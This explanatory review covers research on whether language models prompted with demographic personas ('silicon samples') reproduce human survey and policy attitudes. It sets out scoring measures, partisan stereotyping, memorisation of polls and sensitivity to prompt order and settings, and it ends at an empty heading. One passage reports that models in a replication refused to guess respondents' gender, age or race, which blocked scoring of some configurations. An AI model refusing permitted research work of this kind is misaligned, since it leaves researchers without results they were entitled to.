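# Whether language models given demographic personas reproduce human policy attitudes, and how far this holds across topics

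## How a simulated respondent is made and how its answers are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer survey questions as if they were a particular kind of person. A researcher tells the model that it is, for example, a 52-year-old Republican woman from the Midwest and asks for her view on a policy, and the model picks an answer. Political scientists first tried this on American election surveys, in work published in 2023. Researchers, pollsters and campaigns have since taken it up, partly because it costs very little and takes minutes. The description given to the model is a persona prompt. A persona prompt and the answers it produces make up a simulated respondent, and a set of simulated respondents meant to represent a population is a simulated sample, often called a "silicon sample" in the literature.

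Simulated answers can match what real people say about policy in one sense but not in another. For example, a simulated sample can reproduce the national percentages while giving the wrong answer for nearly every person in it.

### From a real survey to a simulated one

Most studies start from an existing survey. The researcher takes each respondent's age, sex, race, education and so on from the data file and writes one persona prompt per person. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 1,271 simulated respondents, one for each person who took the 2025 wave of a yearly survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. If the real person has also answered the question under test, the researcher can compare the two answers.

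Researchers without individual records instead invent personas that match published population proportions. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, a paper from an AI company, used groups of 500 personas with four attributes each, which for the United States were gender, age band, region and education. Doudkin had no data on how these attributes combine and so assigned each one independently. Such a sample has roughly the right shares of women and graduates, but not necessarily the right share of graduates among women. With only four attributes, many personas were identical, and the 500 amounted to between 57 and 120 distinct prompts. Because no persona corresponds to a real person, researchers can compare such a sample only with population figures, not with individuals.

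A short persona prompt with a question on regulation might read:

> You live in the Midwest of the United States. You are a white woman, 52 years old. You finished high school and did not go to college. You are a Republican and call your political views moderate.
>
> How much confidence do you have that the U.S. government can regulate artificial intelligence effectively?
>
> Options: (1) A great deal, (2) Quite a bit, (3) Some, (4) Not too much, (5) None, (6) Not sure.
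>
> Reply with the number of one option and nothing else.

The woman in the example prompt is invented, and the question is slightly reworded from one in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults. Other prompts give the same facts in the first person ("I am 52 years old") or as an interview transcript. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) assigns the three formats at random so that no single wording drives the result.

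Researchers differ on how to put a questionnaire to the model. Kumagae and Kaneko ask one question at a time and include up to three of the simulated respondent's own earlier answers. They note that most earlier work sends each question as a new request without earlier answers. When two simulated respondents have identical demographics, nothing then links either one's answer on taxes to its answer on guns, so the researcher is in effect pairing their answers at random.

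Researchers can get an answer from the model in several ways. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher with access to these probabilities can look up how likely the model is to reply "1", "2" or "3". Researchers can also make the model choose one option, or have it state a percentage for each. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight variants of these methods, and the choice among them changes the results.

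When a model commits to one answer, that answer depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a low temperature, the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time, so some researchers raise the temperature and ask repeatedly. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) used a temperature of 1.0 and took 30 draws per real respondent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 15 from each of two other models. Bafna and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 once per simulated respondent, at a temperature of 0.3. A few replies will fit none of the options. Bafna and colleagues drop these, while Ahnert and colleagues count them as wrong when scoring individual answers, so a model that often refuses scores lower under the second rule.

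The last step is to combine the answers as an ordinary poll would. Pollsters give more weight to respondents from groups that the poll under-represents, and a simulated respondent can be given the same weight as the real person it is based on. The share choosing an option is the total weight of those who chose it divided by the total weight of everyone who answered. This share is called the topline when it covers the whole population and a subgroup estimate when it covers one group, such as Republicans or Black adults. To compare questions with scales of different lengths, Bafna and colleagues also rescale each question's mean answer to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting 1 and dividing by the number of scale points minus 1. For example, a mean of 4 on a five-point scale becomes 0.75.

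### Demographic personas and digital twins

The prompt above contains a few facts that millions of people share. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or from a long interview with that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, which came to about 128,000 characters of text.

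Research on digital twins is relevant to demographic personas because good studies test both. Peng and colleagues put the same new questions to full twins, to personas with only 14 demographic variables, and to an "empty persona", a prompt that contains no personal information and is the same for every respondent. The empty persona shows how the model answers by default, so any improvement the demographic persona makes on it comes from the demographics. Without that control, a high score may only mean that the model's default answer is a common one.

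Bafna and colleagues' simulated respondents are closer to digital twins than to demographic personas, because each prompt included 258 earlier answers. The study's results are therefore good evidence about simulation in general but weaker evidence about personas built from age, race and party.

"Demographic" is a loose term here. The 14 variables in Peng and colleagues' short personas include political party, ideology and religious attendance. Kumagae and Kaneko also use party and ideology for one of their two surveys, and note that these are political attributes. Including them matters a lot for policy questions, because naming the party gives the model one of the best clues to the answer. Success with such a prompt does not show that the model could have succeeded with age, sex and education alone.

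### The measures

Topline error is the average gap between simulated and human percentages over the answer options. With K options, and with sₖ and hₖ for the simulated and human percentages choosing option k:

> topline error = (1/K) × Σ |sₖ − hₖ|

On the question about regulating AI, Pew Research Center found 1, 4, 20, 41, 26 and 7 percent for the six options in the order shown. If a simulated sample gave 0, 0, 30, 60, 10 and 0 percent, the gaps would be 1, 4, 10, 19, 16 and 7 points, and the topline error would be their average, 9.5 points. But the combined share with little or no confidence would be 70 percent in the simulation and 67 percent in the survey, a gap of only 3 points. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which options it covers and whether any were combined.

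Subgroup error is the same calculation inside one group, often averaged over many groups. Some papers use related measures. For unordered options, Ahnert and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps. For ordered scales, they use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far answers are misplaced along the scale, so confusing "strongly agree" with "strongly disagree" adds more error than confusing it with "agree".

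Errors in different groups can cancel, so a simulation with a small average error can still misstate the difference between groups. If it puts support for a rule 3 points too high among Republicans and 3 points too low among Democrats, and the groups are of equal size, the overall figure is right but the gap between the parties is off by 6 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the bias in a simple comparison of two groups as Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z), where Z marks group membership and ε is the simulated answer minus the human one.

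The remaining measures work on one question at a time. Individual-level accuracy and correlation across respondents need a human answer for each simulated one, as in the studies by Peng and colleagues. With sᵢ and hᵢ for the simulated and human answers of person i:

> individual-level accuracy = 1 − (average of |sᵢ − hᵢ|) / (highest minus lowest possible answer)
>
> correlation across respondents = correlation between sᵢ and hᵢ over all persons i
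>
> difference in means = (simulated mean − human mean) / human standard deviation
>
> ratio of standard deviations = simulated standard deviation / human standard deviation

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, accuracy for that person is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation measures whether the simulation puts people in the right order, even if their exact answers don't match. Glass's Δ is the difference in means divided by the human standard deviation. It leaves out the simulated standard deviation because the two groups often differ in spread, and a simulation with very little spread would distort the measure. If the ratio of the simulated to the human standard deviation is below 1, simulated respondents differ from one another less than people do.

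### A worked example

Five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. Their answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.58. Here are three invented simulations of them.

| Simulated answers | Topline error (points) | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across respondents | Difference in means | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 32 | 0.70 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
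| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The simulation that answers 3 every time has the right mean but no spread. Its answers are never more than two steps off, so its accuracy is still 0.70. Its correlation is undefined because its answers do not vary; Peng and colleagues enter a zero in such cases. The simulation that answers 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 reproduces the mean, the spread and every percentage exactly, but it reverses the order of the respondents. A pollster who wanted only the overall percentages would not notice, but a campaign that used it to decide whom to canvass would choose the wrong people. The simulation that answers 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 orders people almost perfectly but makes the public look half a standard deviation more favourable than it is.

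The claim that a model "reproduces human attitudes" may be about percentages, group differences, individual people, rank order or spread, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. It may also be about which attitudes occur together in the same person. A program that draws each answer independently from the human percentages will match the overall percentages on every question, but Kumagae and Kaneko point out that it can produce respondents whose combinations of answers no human holds. Doudkin adds that a model can be asked directly what share of the public holds a view, without personas. If that works equally well, matching the overall percentages cannot show that the model has simulated anyone.

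Accuracy figures in particular should be compared with a baseline. Random answers would score 0.60 on average in the example, and they scored 0.629 across the wide range of questions in Peng and colleagues' studies. An accuracy of 0.75 is only about 0.12 above that second baseline. Some papers also divide accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again, which raised the figure from 72 to 88 percent in an earlier test of twins that Peng and colleagues cite. This adjustment is reasonable because nobody can predict answers that people do not repeat, but adjusted and unadjusted figures are not comparable.

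"Correlation" also needs care, because studies compute it in different ways. A correlation across many questions for one person is usually much higher than one across many people for one question, because some statements are popular with nearly everybody and a model can learn which. Bafna and colleagues use a third version, which ranks questions by their average answer and does not compare individuals.

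### Memorisation, post-training and pre-registration

Language models are trained on enormous collections of text that include published polls. A model that reproduces a poll result may have inferred what people like the persona think, or it may have memorised the published figures, and the score is the same either way. Hullman and colleagues explain that if test questions were in the training text, the score overstates how well the model will do on questions that were not. Outsiders can rarely check for this, because the companies behind the largest models typically disclose only the date at which the training text ends. Asking the model doesn't settle the question either. When Doudkin asked models to recite published tables, they declined, but a model could still draw on a remembered figure and adjust it.

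Post-training is further training, much of it based on people's ratings of a model's replies, that turns a system for continuing text into a helpful and cautious assistant. It can shift the opinions a model expresses, including under a persona prompt. Peng and colleagues name it as one possible source of the slant they found in their twins, alongside the original training text and the model's standing instructions. On scoring, Ahnert and colleagues suggest that the probabilities of single tokens are a poor guide to the answers of post-trained models.

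Pre-registration is a dated public record of a study's questions, methods and analysis, made before the researchers see the data. It keeps them from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that makes the model look best. It covers only what it lists. Peng and colleagues, for example, registered their studies, outcomes and basic scores, and treat the rest of their analysis as exploratory. Pre-registration also doesn't rule out memorisation, since researchers could pre-register a test on a ten-year-old poll. Ruling that out requires recording the model's predictions before the human answers exist, which makes the test prospective. Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions on July 8, 2026, before the new wave of the Baltimore survey began. However, ten of their 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 wave, and a model's training data might have included those results, so they also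 scored the other twelve separately.

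## Comparisons with opinion polls already taken

The cheapest way to test a simulated sample is to compare it with an existing poll. The first such comparisons used American election surveys, and the results looked very good.

### The first studies

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) wrote short first-person descriptions of respondents to the American National Election Studies, an academic survey held around presidential elections. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, then completed each description with a vote. The simulated votes for the elections from 2012 to 2020 correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *AI-generated survey data*, an online overview of this research, but the method failed for independents.

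Besides matching votes, Argyle and colleagues looked for "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the links between background, beliefs and attitudes in a model's answers match those in a particular human group. On this view, a model contains a range of opinions rather than a single one, and the right description elicits a given group's answers.

Votes are easier to predict than policy views, though, because the descriptions included party and ideology, and most American partisans vote for their own party's candidate. A model that has learned this will get most partisans' votes right. The failure with independents is consistent with this explanation. Party is a weaker guide to what a Republican thinks of fuel standards or Medicaid.

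Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used questions from Pew surveys. Their main comparison used the models' default answers, without a persona. Every demographic group they examined was closer to the general public than any model was, and post-training on human feedback made the match worse. A persona prompt has to shift the model's answers away from these defaults.

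Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to simulate answers to the election surveys. They built personas from real respondents of 2016 and 2020 and asked how warmly each felt towards various social and political groups. The simulated averages were about right, but the answers varied too little. The links between characteristics and feelings were also unreliable. When they ran the same regressions on human and simulated data, 48 percent of the coefficients differed, and about a third of those had the wrong sign. A researcher using the simulated data to study, for example, whether older people feel warmer towards a group could easily have reported the opposite of the truth. The results also changed over time as OpenAI updated the model, and they were worse when the prompt left out party and ideology.

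All these models are long superseded. Most of the faults have nevertheless turned up again in later work.

### Thirty policy issues

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) complain in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later papers have mostly cited Bisbee and colleagues as evidence that models get toplines right, which is only half of what Bisbee and colleagues found. Their own study is the closest of all to the question of policy attitudes. They used the 30 policy questions in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of American adults. The 17,673 respondents said whether they supported or opposed policies on abortion, the environment, guns and policing, health care, immigration and trade. The persona prompts gave respondents' party and ideology as well as their demographics.

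The January 2026 text is an unfinished draft. Its abstract gives the number of models as 18, but its tables list about 30. The models range from small open ones that run on a laptop to commercial ones such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Most are small or cheap versions, so the results provide little evidence of how well a leading company's largest model could do.

On individual answers the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, was right 72 percent of the time and the worst 61 percent. Size helped a little. The commercial models averaged 71 percent, large and medium-sized open models 70 percent and the two smallest classes 67 percent. Since a model can score well on a lopsided question by always giving the popular answer, Shor and colleagues also report how far each model improves on that strategy:

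> proportionate reduction in error = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁

E₁ is the number of errors made by always giving the majority answer, and E₂ is the number the model makes. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.35, so it removed about a third of the errors. Even this may overstate the models' performance. The published figures imply that the majority answer was right only about 57 percent of the time, which is low for a set of questions that includes background checks for gun buyers, a policy nearly everyone supports. The baseline was probably the single most common answer across all the questions. If so, a model could beat it just by knowing which policies are popular, without using the persona.

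The models also rated their own confidence, and for some of them the rating was useful. Google's Gemma 3 (12B) rated a third of its answers high-confidence, and 83 percent of those were right. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rated 89 percent of its answers high-confidence, but 72 percent of those were right, barely more than its overall rate.

Argyle and colleagues argued that random mistakes about individuals need not matter, because they cancel in the total. The table gives the error in the share supporting each policy for selected models. With only two options, this is the same as the topline error.

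| Model | Individual answers right (%) | Mean topline error (points) | Largest error on one issue | Median error, Democrats | Median error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72 | 8 | 30 | 12 | 25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71 | 10 | 38 | 12 | 30 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72 | 10 | 28 | 12 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70 | 10 | 31 | 10 | 29 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 71 | 10 | 70 | 13 | 29 |
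| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 14 | 61 | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 68 | 15 | 39 | 12 | 24 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 65 | 24 | 57 | 14 | 28 |

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. The best model tested missed by 8 points on average, and a user could not have known in advance which issue would be off by 30. The models identified the majority position correctly on 63 to 93 percent of issues. Newer models were not clearly better. GPT-5 mini had a larger average error than GPT-3.5, which is about three years older, and Shor and colleagues do not see improvement fast enough to solve the problem soon.

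### Party as the main clue

The last two columns of the table show the errors by party. In every model that Shor and colleagues tested, the median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats, usually about twice as large. Gemini 3 Flash is the extreme case. Its median topline error was under 7 points, among the lowest of all, but it was off by 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. With GPT-3.5, the error averaged about 21 points within the parties but was 10 points for the whole sample. The model systematically overstated how far apart the parties are, so roughly half of the error cancelled out in the total.

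A second analysis supports the same conclusion. Shor and colleagues used all the answers together to place every real and simulated person on one left-right scale. Real and simulated positions correlated at 0.70 to 0.76, far better than on single questions. However, the simulated parties were too far apart in 26 of the 27 models, and the error was often larger in models that predicted individual answers better. The distance between the parties was typically 120 percent too wide in the small open models and 262 percent too wide in the commercial ones.

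To see which parts of the persona the models were using, Shor and colleagues regressed both the human and the simulated answers to each question on the respondents' characteristics. On every issue, party was a much stronger predictor of the simulated answers than of the human ones. The researchers found much less evidence that the models used the other characteristics accurately. Real Republicans differ about Medicaid or carbon dioxide limits, partly by income, age and religion, and a model that relies on little besides party will miss these differences.

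GPT-3.5's overall support figures show the same pattern. In one set of runs, eight policies that Democrats tend to favour, including limits on carbon dioxide, higher fuel efficiency, an expansion of Medicare and legal status for immigrants, all received between 65 and 67.4 percent support. One would expect such similar figures if nearly all the simulated Democrats and most independents supported each policy and nearly all the Republicans opposed it. Support would then depend on the sample's party makeup and hardly at all on the policy.

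The paper's title is a question about whether models infer opinions, remember them or fall back on stereotypes. Its regressions are evidence that they use stereotypes, at least about political party. The regressions cannot distinguish inference from memory, and the section of the draft meant to explain all three possibilities has only a heading.

### Rare groups

Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that simulated samples work for people whom pollsters find hard to reach, although companies that sell the samples often recommend them for this purpose. Santurkar and colleagues found that the models fitted older adults, widowed people and Mormons particularly badly. *Performance and Biases of Large Language Models in Public Opinion Simulation* (Qu and Wang, 2024) found that predictions were most accurate for educated, liberal, upper-class white men.

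Shor and colleagues report that performance "deteriorates substantially" for less common groups such as Black Republicans. Their table, which uses only GPT-3.5, is less clear. The average error for Black Republicans was 27 points, slightly below the 30 for Republicans in general. The evidence for a decline is that the model correctly predicted which side the majority of Black Republicans took on only half of the issues, no better than chance, compared with 80 percent for all Republicans and 90 percent for Black Democrats.

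The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so the human percentages are uncertain by about 9 points in either direction. If the group is also closely divided on many issues, a small error is enough to misidentify the majority view. It is safer to conclude that the model gave similar answers for Black Republicans and other Republicans, and was badly wrong about both groups. That still defeats the purpose of simulating a rare group, since the buyer wants to know how its members differ from everyone else.

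### The order of the details

Shor and colleagues then varied only the order in which the prompt listed the persona's characteristics. They ran GPT-3.5 on 200 respondents with 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest and lowest toplines were at least 10 points apart. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 percent. For two policies, cutting police spending and joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, the order determined whether a majority of the simulated public was in favour.

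These are extremes out of 100 runs. The standard deviation was between 1 and 4 points, so two researchers who chose different orders would usually land within a few points of each other. Shor and colleagues also report no runs that repeat a single order, so it is hard to say how much of the variation comes from the order and how much from randomness in the model's answers. Still, an ordinary margin of error does not include this variation, and simulating more people does not remove it.

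### Pew's digital twins

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published by Pew Research Center in September 2026, Smith and colleagues compared the Center's own polls with answers from digital twins, each with a profile of background information. They concluded that simulated surveys do a poor job of estimating public opinion and are especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

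The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* describes two faults in particular. The simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, and on some questions they gave nearly unanimous answers when real people were divided. Both faults can occur in the same survey. If the model connects a question with party or race, the simulated members of each group cluster around a stereotyped answer, which widens the gap between groups; otherwise, respondents from every group cluster around the same answer.

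Pew's work depends on interviewing people, and it holds that interviews are essential to measuring opinion, so it has a stake in the result. But Shor and colleagues also found larger errors for Republicans, using another survey and mostly different details about respondents. Their GPT-3.5 results only partly match Pew's finding for Black adults. The average error was somewhat larger for Black than for white respondents among Democrats (21 points against 17) and independents (19 against 17), but not among Republicans.

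### Simulated citizens without a party

Leaving political information out of the personas makes the test harder and brings them closer to purely demographic personas. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on recent models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They wanted to know whether language models could imitate a public debate, and first checked whether the simulated citizens' opinions matched the public's.

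The researchers asked 640 invented Korean personas, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region, eight policy questions from two national surveys. Four questions were about the environment and four about the low birth rate, and each offered two positions in random order. The main model was GPT-6-sol, from OpenAI's current generation. The researchers then removed the persona in stages to see what each part contributed. The table shows the percentage choosing the first of the two positions.

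| Question | No persona | Demographics only | Demographics and life story | Human survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental priority | 100 | 95 | 90 | 68 |
| Means of environmental policy | 18 | 38 | 43 | 54 |
| Climate strategy | 1 | 89 | 97 | 70 |
| Climate technology | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |
| Work and family | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Education and care | 100 | 90 | 79 | 58 |
| Economic support | 0 | 15 | 11 | 56 |
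| Housing | 49 | 97 | 98 | 53 |
| Average gap from the survey (points) | 41 | 30 | 31 | |

On each of the eight questions, between 51 and 70 percent of Koreans chose the first position, while the simulated Koreans were nearly unanimous on most of them. Guessing 50 percent for every question would have missed by an average of 9 points, compared with about 30 for the personas. Adding demographics brought the average closer to the survey, but adding a full life story brought it no closer. On climate technology, the life story moved the simulated figure from 76 percent to 12, overshooting the survey figure of 51.

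The question on the means of environmental policy, the one most directly about regulation, asked whether people preferred stronger penalties and enforcement or voluntary efforts by citizens and companies. The personas came closest to the public on this question, with 43 percent choosing enforcement compared with 54 percent of people surveyed. But the model got the age pattern wrong. Only 32 percent of its personas aged 60 and over chose enforcement, the lowest share of any age group. In the survey, 53 percent of people that age chose it, slightly more than the 49 percent of those under 30. A ministry relying on the simulation would have expected resistance from older people that the survey does not show.

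The personas reproduced group differences no better on the other questions. Jang and colleagues compared demographic groups 110 times to see which was more in favour. The personas matched the direction of the survey difference in 49 comparisons and reversed it in 51, and the other 10 were ties. Many of the human differences are small enough to be sampling noise, but among the 39 larger than 5 points, the personas matched 14 and reversed 19.

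Jang and colleagues repeated the survey at a temperature of 1, because the original setting of 0 can turn a slight lean towards one answer into unanimity. The average gap stayed at 31 points. They also tried the original questionnaires, which had more answer options, and five other models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1. The six models were between 23 and 31 points from the public, and none got the direction of group differences right in most comparisons.

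Jang and colleagues also found the mismatch outside Korea, when they had 256 American personas answer in English and compared the answers with Pew figures. In another test, they based the personas on real people instead of inventing them, using the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 Korean poll about two unfinished nuclear reactors. These personas also failed to match the panel's initial opinions.

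The errors in this study are about three times as large as those of the better models in Shor and colleagues' study, although the models are newer. The countries and questions differ, so the cause is uncertain, but the party label is a likely reason. When the prompt names a party, a model that answers by stereotype gives Democrats and Republicans opposite answers, and the topline falls somewhere in the middle, where most real toplines are. Without a party, little distinguishes the personas, and they all give the model's default answer. If that is right, much of the accuracy of toplines in American studies comes from the researchers supplying the correct number of Democrats and Republicans.

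### Polls the model may have seen

Human polls also contain errors, so some of a model's apparent error may come from the poll it is compared with. Pew Research Center warns that opt-in polls, which anyone can join online, have produced false figures for young adults and for rare behaviours. The Cooperative Election Study recruits from an opt-in panel. Pew also warns that even polls with random samples have had large errors because of poor weighting. Polling error matters for a gap of 3 or 4 points, but it can hardly explain gaps of 25 or 30 points among thousands of Republicans.

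A more serious weakness of the design is that the models may have memorised survey results. Shor and colleagues chose the 2021 survey because that was the last year they were reasonably sure every model's training data covered. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it also means the training data could have included published tables, news reports and academic papers based on the survey. The same could be true of the American National Election Studies, which Argyle and Bisbee and their colleagues used and which are among the most widely analysed surveys in political science.

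A model may, for example, have read many times that about nine in ten Americans want background checks for gun buyers. This does no harm if a user wants to know what Americans think about background checks, though reading the poll would be easier. But a good score on that question is weak evidence that the model can predict opinion on a regulation proposed last week, because there are no reported poll results on the new rule for it to have read.

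Failures in these comparisons are therefore easier to interpret than successes. Familiarity with a poll should help a model, so if it misses the Republican figure by 25 points on a well-known survey, there is little reason to expect it to do better on an unknown one. A close match may come as much from recall, or from a correct party mix, as from inference. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the polling firm Verasight's test of its own system, the simulation came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Recall may partly explain the difference, but party alone also nearly determines what an American thinks of the president.

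## How much results depend on the researcher's choices

Shor and colleagues moved some toplines by 10 points or more by reordering the details in a persona prompt. Anyone who simulates a survey also has to choose a model, a temperature, a set of personal details and a way of asking for the answer, often without a good reason for the choice. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reviewed 75 preprints on simulated respondents. Researchers collected answers a few at a time in 66 of them and all at once in 17, with eight using both methods. Few if any explained why they chose their method.

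### The same people simulated 252 ways

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, kept the human data fixed and varied the method. The data came from 85 people who completed two short psychological scales. One measures belief in a just world, the view that people generally get what they deserve. The other compares gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Neither measures policy attitudes, although both measure something close to attitudes about fairness.

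Cummins simulated the 85 people using 252 configurations, which combined nine models, several settings of temperature or reasoning effort (how much a model works through before answering), three amounts of personal information and three ways of presenting the items. The models received either no personal information, only age and gender, or a full profile that included income and political identity. Cummins then scored each configuration on how well it ranked people, how closely its distribution of scores resembled the human one, and whether it recovered the correlation between the two scales.

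| Measure | Human figure | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with people's own scores, just-world scale | | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Rank correlation with people's own scores, gut feelings | | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from the human distribution, just-world scale | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Distance from the human distribution, gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

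The distances are Wasserstein distances, where 0 means identical distributions. The human figure is the typical distance between two random halves of the human sample. The simulated ranges cover the middle 95 percent of configurations.

No configuration ranked people well. The correlation between the scales varied most, and depending on the configuration, a researcher could have reported a negative relationship, none or a very strong one. The configuration closest to the human correlation used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00, and lowering it to 0 gave 0.17. A researcher without the human data could not have known which setting to use.

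The small sample accounts for some of the variation. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations' typical error of 0.26. But sampling error in a group of 85 would give correlations a standard deviation of only about 0.10, and the standard deviation was 0.37 among configurations with a temperature of 0, where chance plays little part in the model's answers. The seven configurations that did best against the human halves used little or no demographic information, so their success is very unlikely to have come from simulating particular people.

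A configuration's score on one measure was a poor guide to its scores on the others. Configurations that ranked people better on one scale tended to rank them only slightly better on the other, with a correlation of 0.25. On the just-world scale, configurations that ranked people better also tended to match the human distribution more closely. But how closely a configuration matched the distribution on one scale was almost unrelated to how closely it matched the distribution on the other. Configurations that ranked people better on the just-world scale were, if anything, worse at recovering the link between the scales.

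Cummins then tested a published success in the same way. Argyle and colleagues had measured how strongly each pair of eleven personal and political variables was associated in the 2016 election survey, and found that GPT-3 reproduced the pattern, with a correlation of 0.72 between the human and simulated associations. Cummins repeated the analysis on 500 respondents with 66 configurations. Thirteen could not be scored, mainly because the models refused to guess people's gender, age or race. The other 53 gave correlations between 0.23 and 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

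Another team making equally reasonable choices could have concluded that the method fails. This does not mean that Argyle and colleagues picked a flattering result. The best configuration was GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with a full profile written as a narrative. In the first study, the same model, temperature and amount of information ranked in the bottom third at recovering the link between the two scales.

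### The model and the answer format

How researchers extract an answer from a model can matter as much as the prompt. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million answers from ten open models to questions from four political surveys. On how Germans voted, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 differed by more than 0.35 between the best and worst specifications, counting only those that beat a shuffled set of human answers. Reading off the probability of the first token, a popular method, generally did poorly. Forcing the model to choose from the listed options worked best for individual answers, and having it state a percentage for each option worked best for subgroups. Letting the model reason at length first did not consistently help.

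The popular method, using first-token probabilities, was also unstable. Ahnert and colleagues asked models the same questions with the options lettered or written out, and in normal or reverse order. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models' agreement between versions was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to choose from the list. But three of the four surveys covered only vote choice, and the gaps between methods were much smaller on the seven Pew questions about social and cultural change.

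Simulating individuals may be the wrong way to estimate the overall distribution of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares sampling one persona at a time with asking for the whole distribution in a single request. The single request more than halved the gap from the human results. Changing the temperature did not fix the persona method, and varying the question wording and option order between calls reduced its error by only 21 percent.

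Some choices matter less, such as how many answers the model is asked to give at once. Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans' answers on immigration and ethical norms, asking for either a few answers at a time or all of them together. Asking for them all together matched the human data at least as well and took 50 hours of computing instead of 335. Both versions had the same main faults, including too little variation between respondents.

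Improving the settings has also had limited success in producing simulated respondents whose complete sets of answers are realistic. Kumagae and Kaneko measured how far real people's complete sets of answers were from the nearest simulated set. Larger models, more reasoning and a full record of the respondent's earlier answers helped in some cases. No setting they tried did as well as a simple statistical model, though that model had the advantage of being fitted to the human answers.

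### With and without a persona

The most basic choice is whether to use a persona at all. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, an international academic survey. For each real respondent, two small open models each answered once with a persona and once without. The persona included up to eight details, such as age, education, income, religion and ethnicity, but not political party.

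Adding a persona raised the share of people's answers that Qwen3-4B matched from 39.1 to 39.8 percent, and lowered Llama-2-13B's share from 37.0 to 36.6 percent. Random guessing would have matched 27.3 percent, so nearly all of the improvement on guessing came from the models' default answers. Results on most questions hardly changed with a persona, but a few changed a lot. On confidence in the United Nations, for example, the persona helped both models match people's exact answers. The largest changes tended to occur in small demographic groups, where the estimates are least certain.

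Both models are weak by current standards, and Taday Morocho and colleagues used one prompt wording and one run. But Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found a similar problem with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. This is a harder test than a comparison with no persona, because the average comes from the human data. Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so switching models can change which group a simulation misrepresents.

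Personas sometimes help. In Jang and colleagues' Korean study, adding demographics brought the answers closer to the public's, though the default answers were so one-sided that almost any variation would have been an improvement. In Cummins's first study, models given fuller profiles generally ranked people better, though still not well. The benefit depends on the question, the model and the details supplied, so Taday Morocho and colleagues recommend always publishing results both with and without a persona.

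### Personas written by the model

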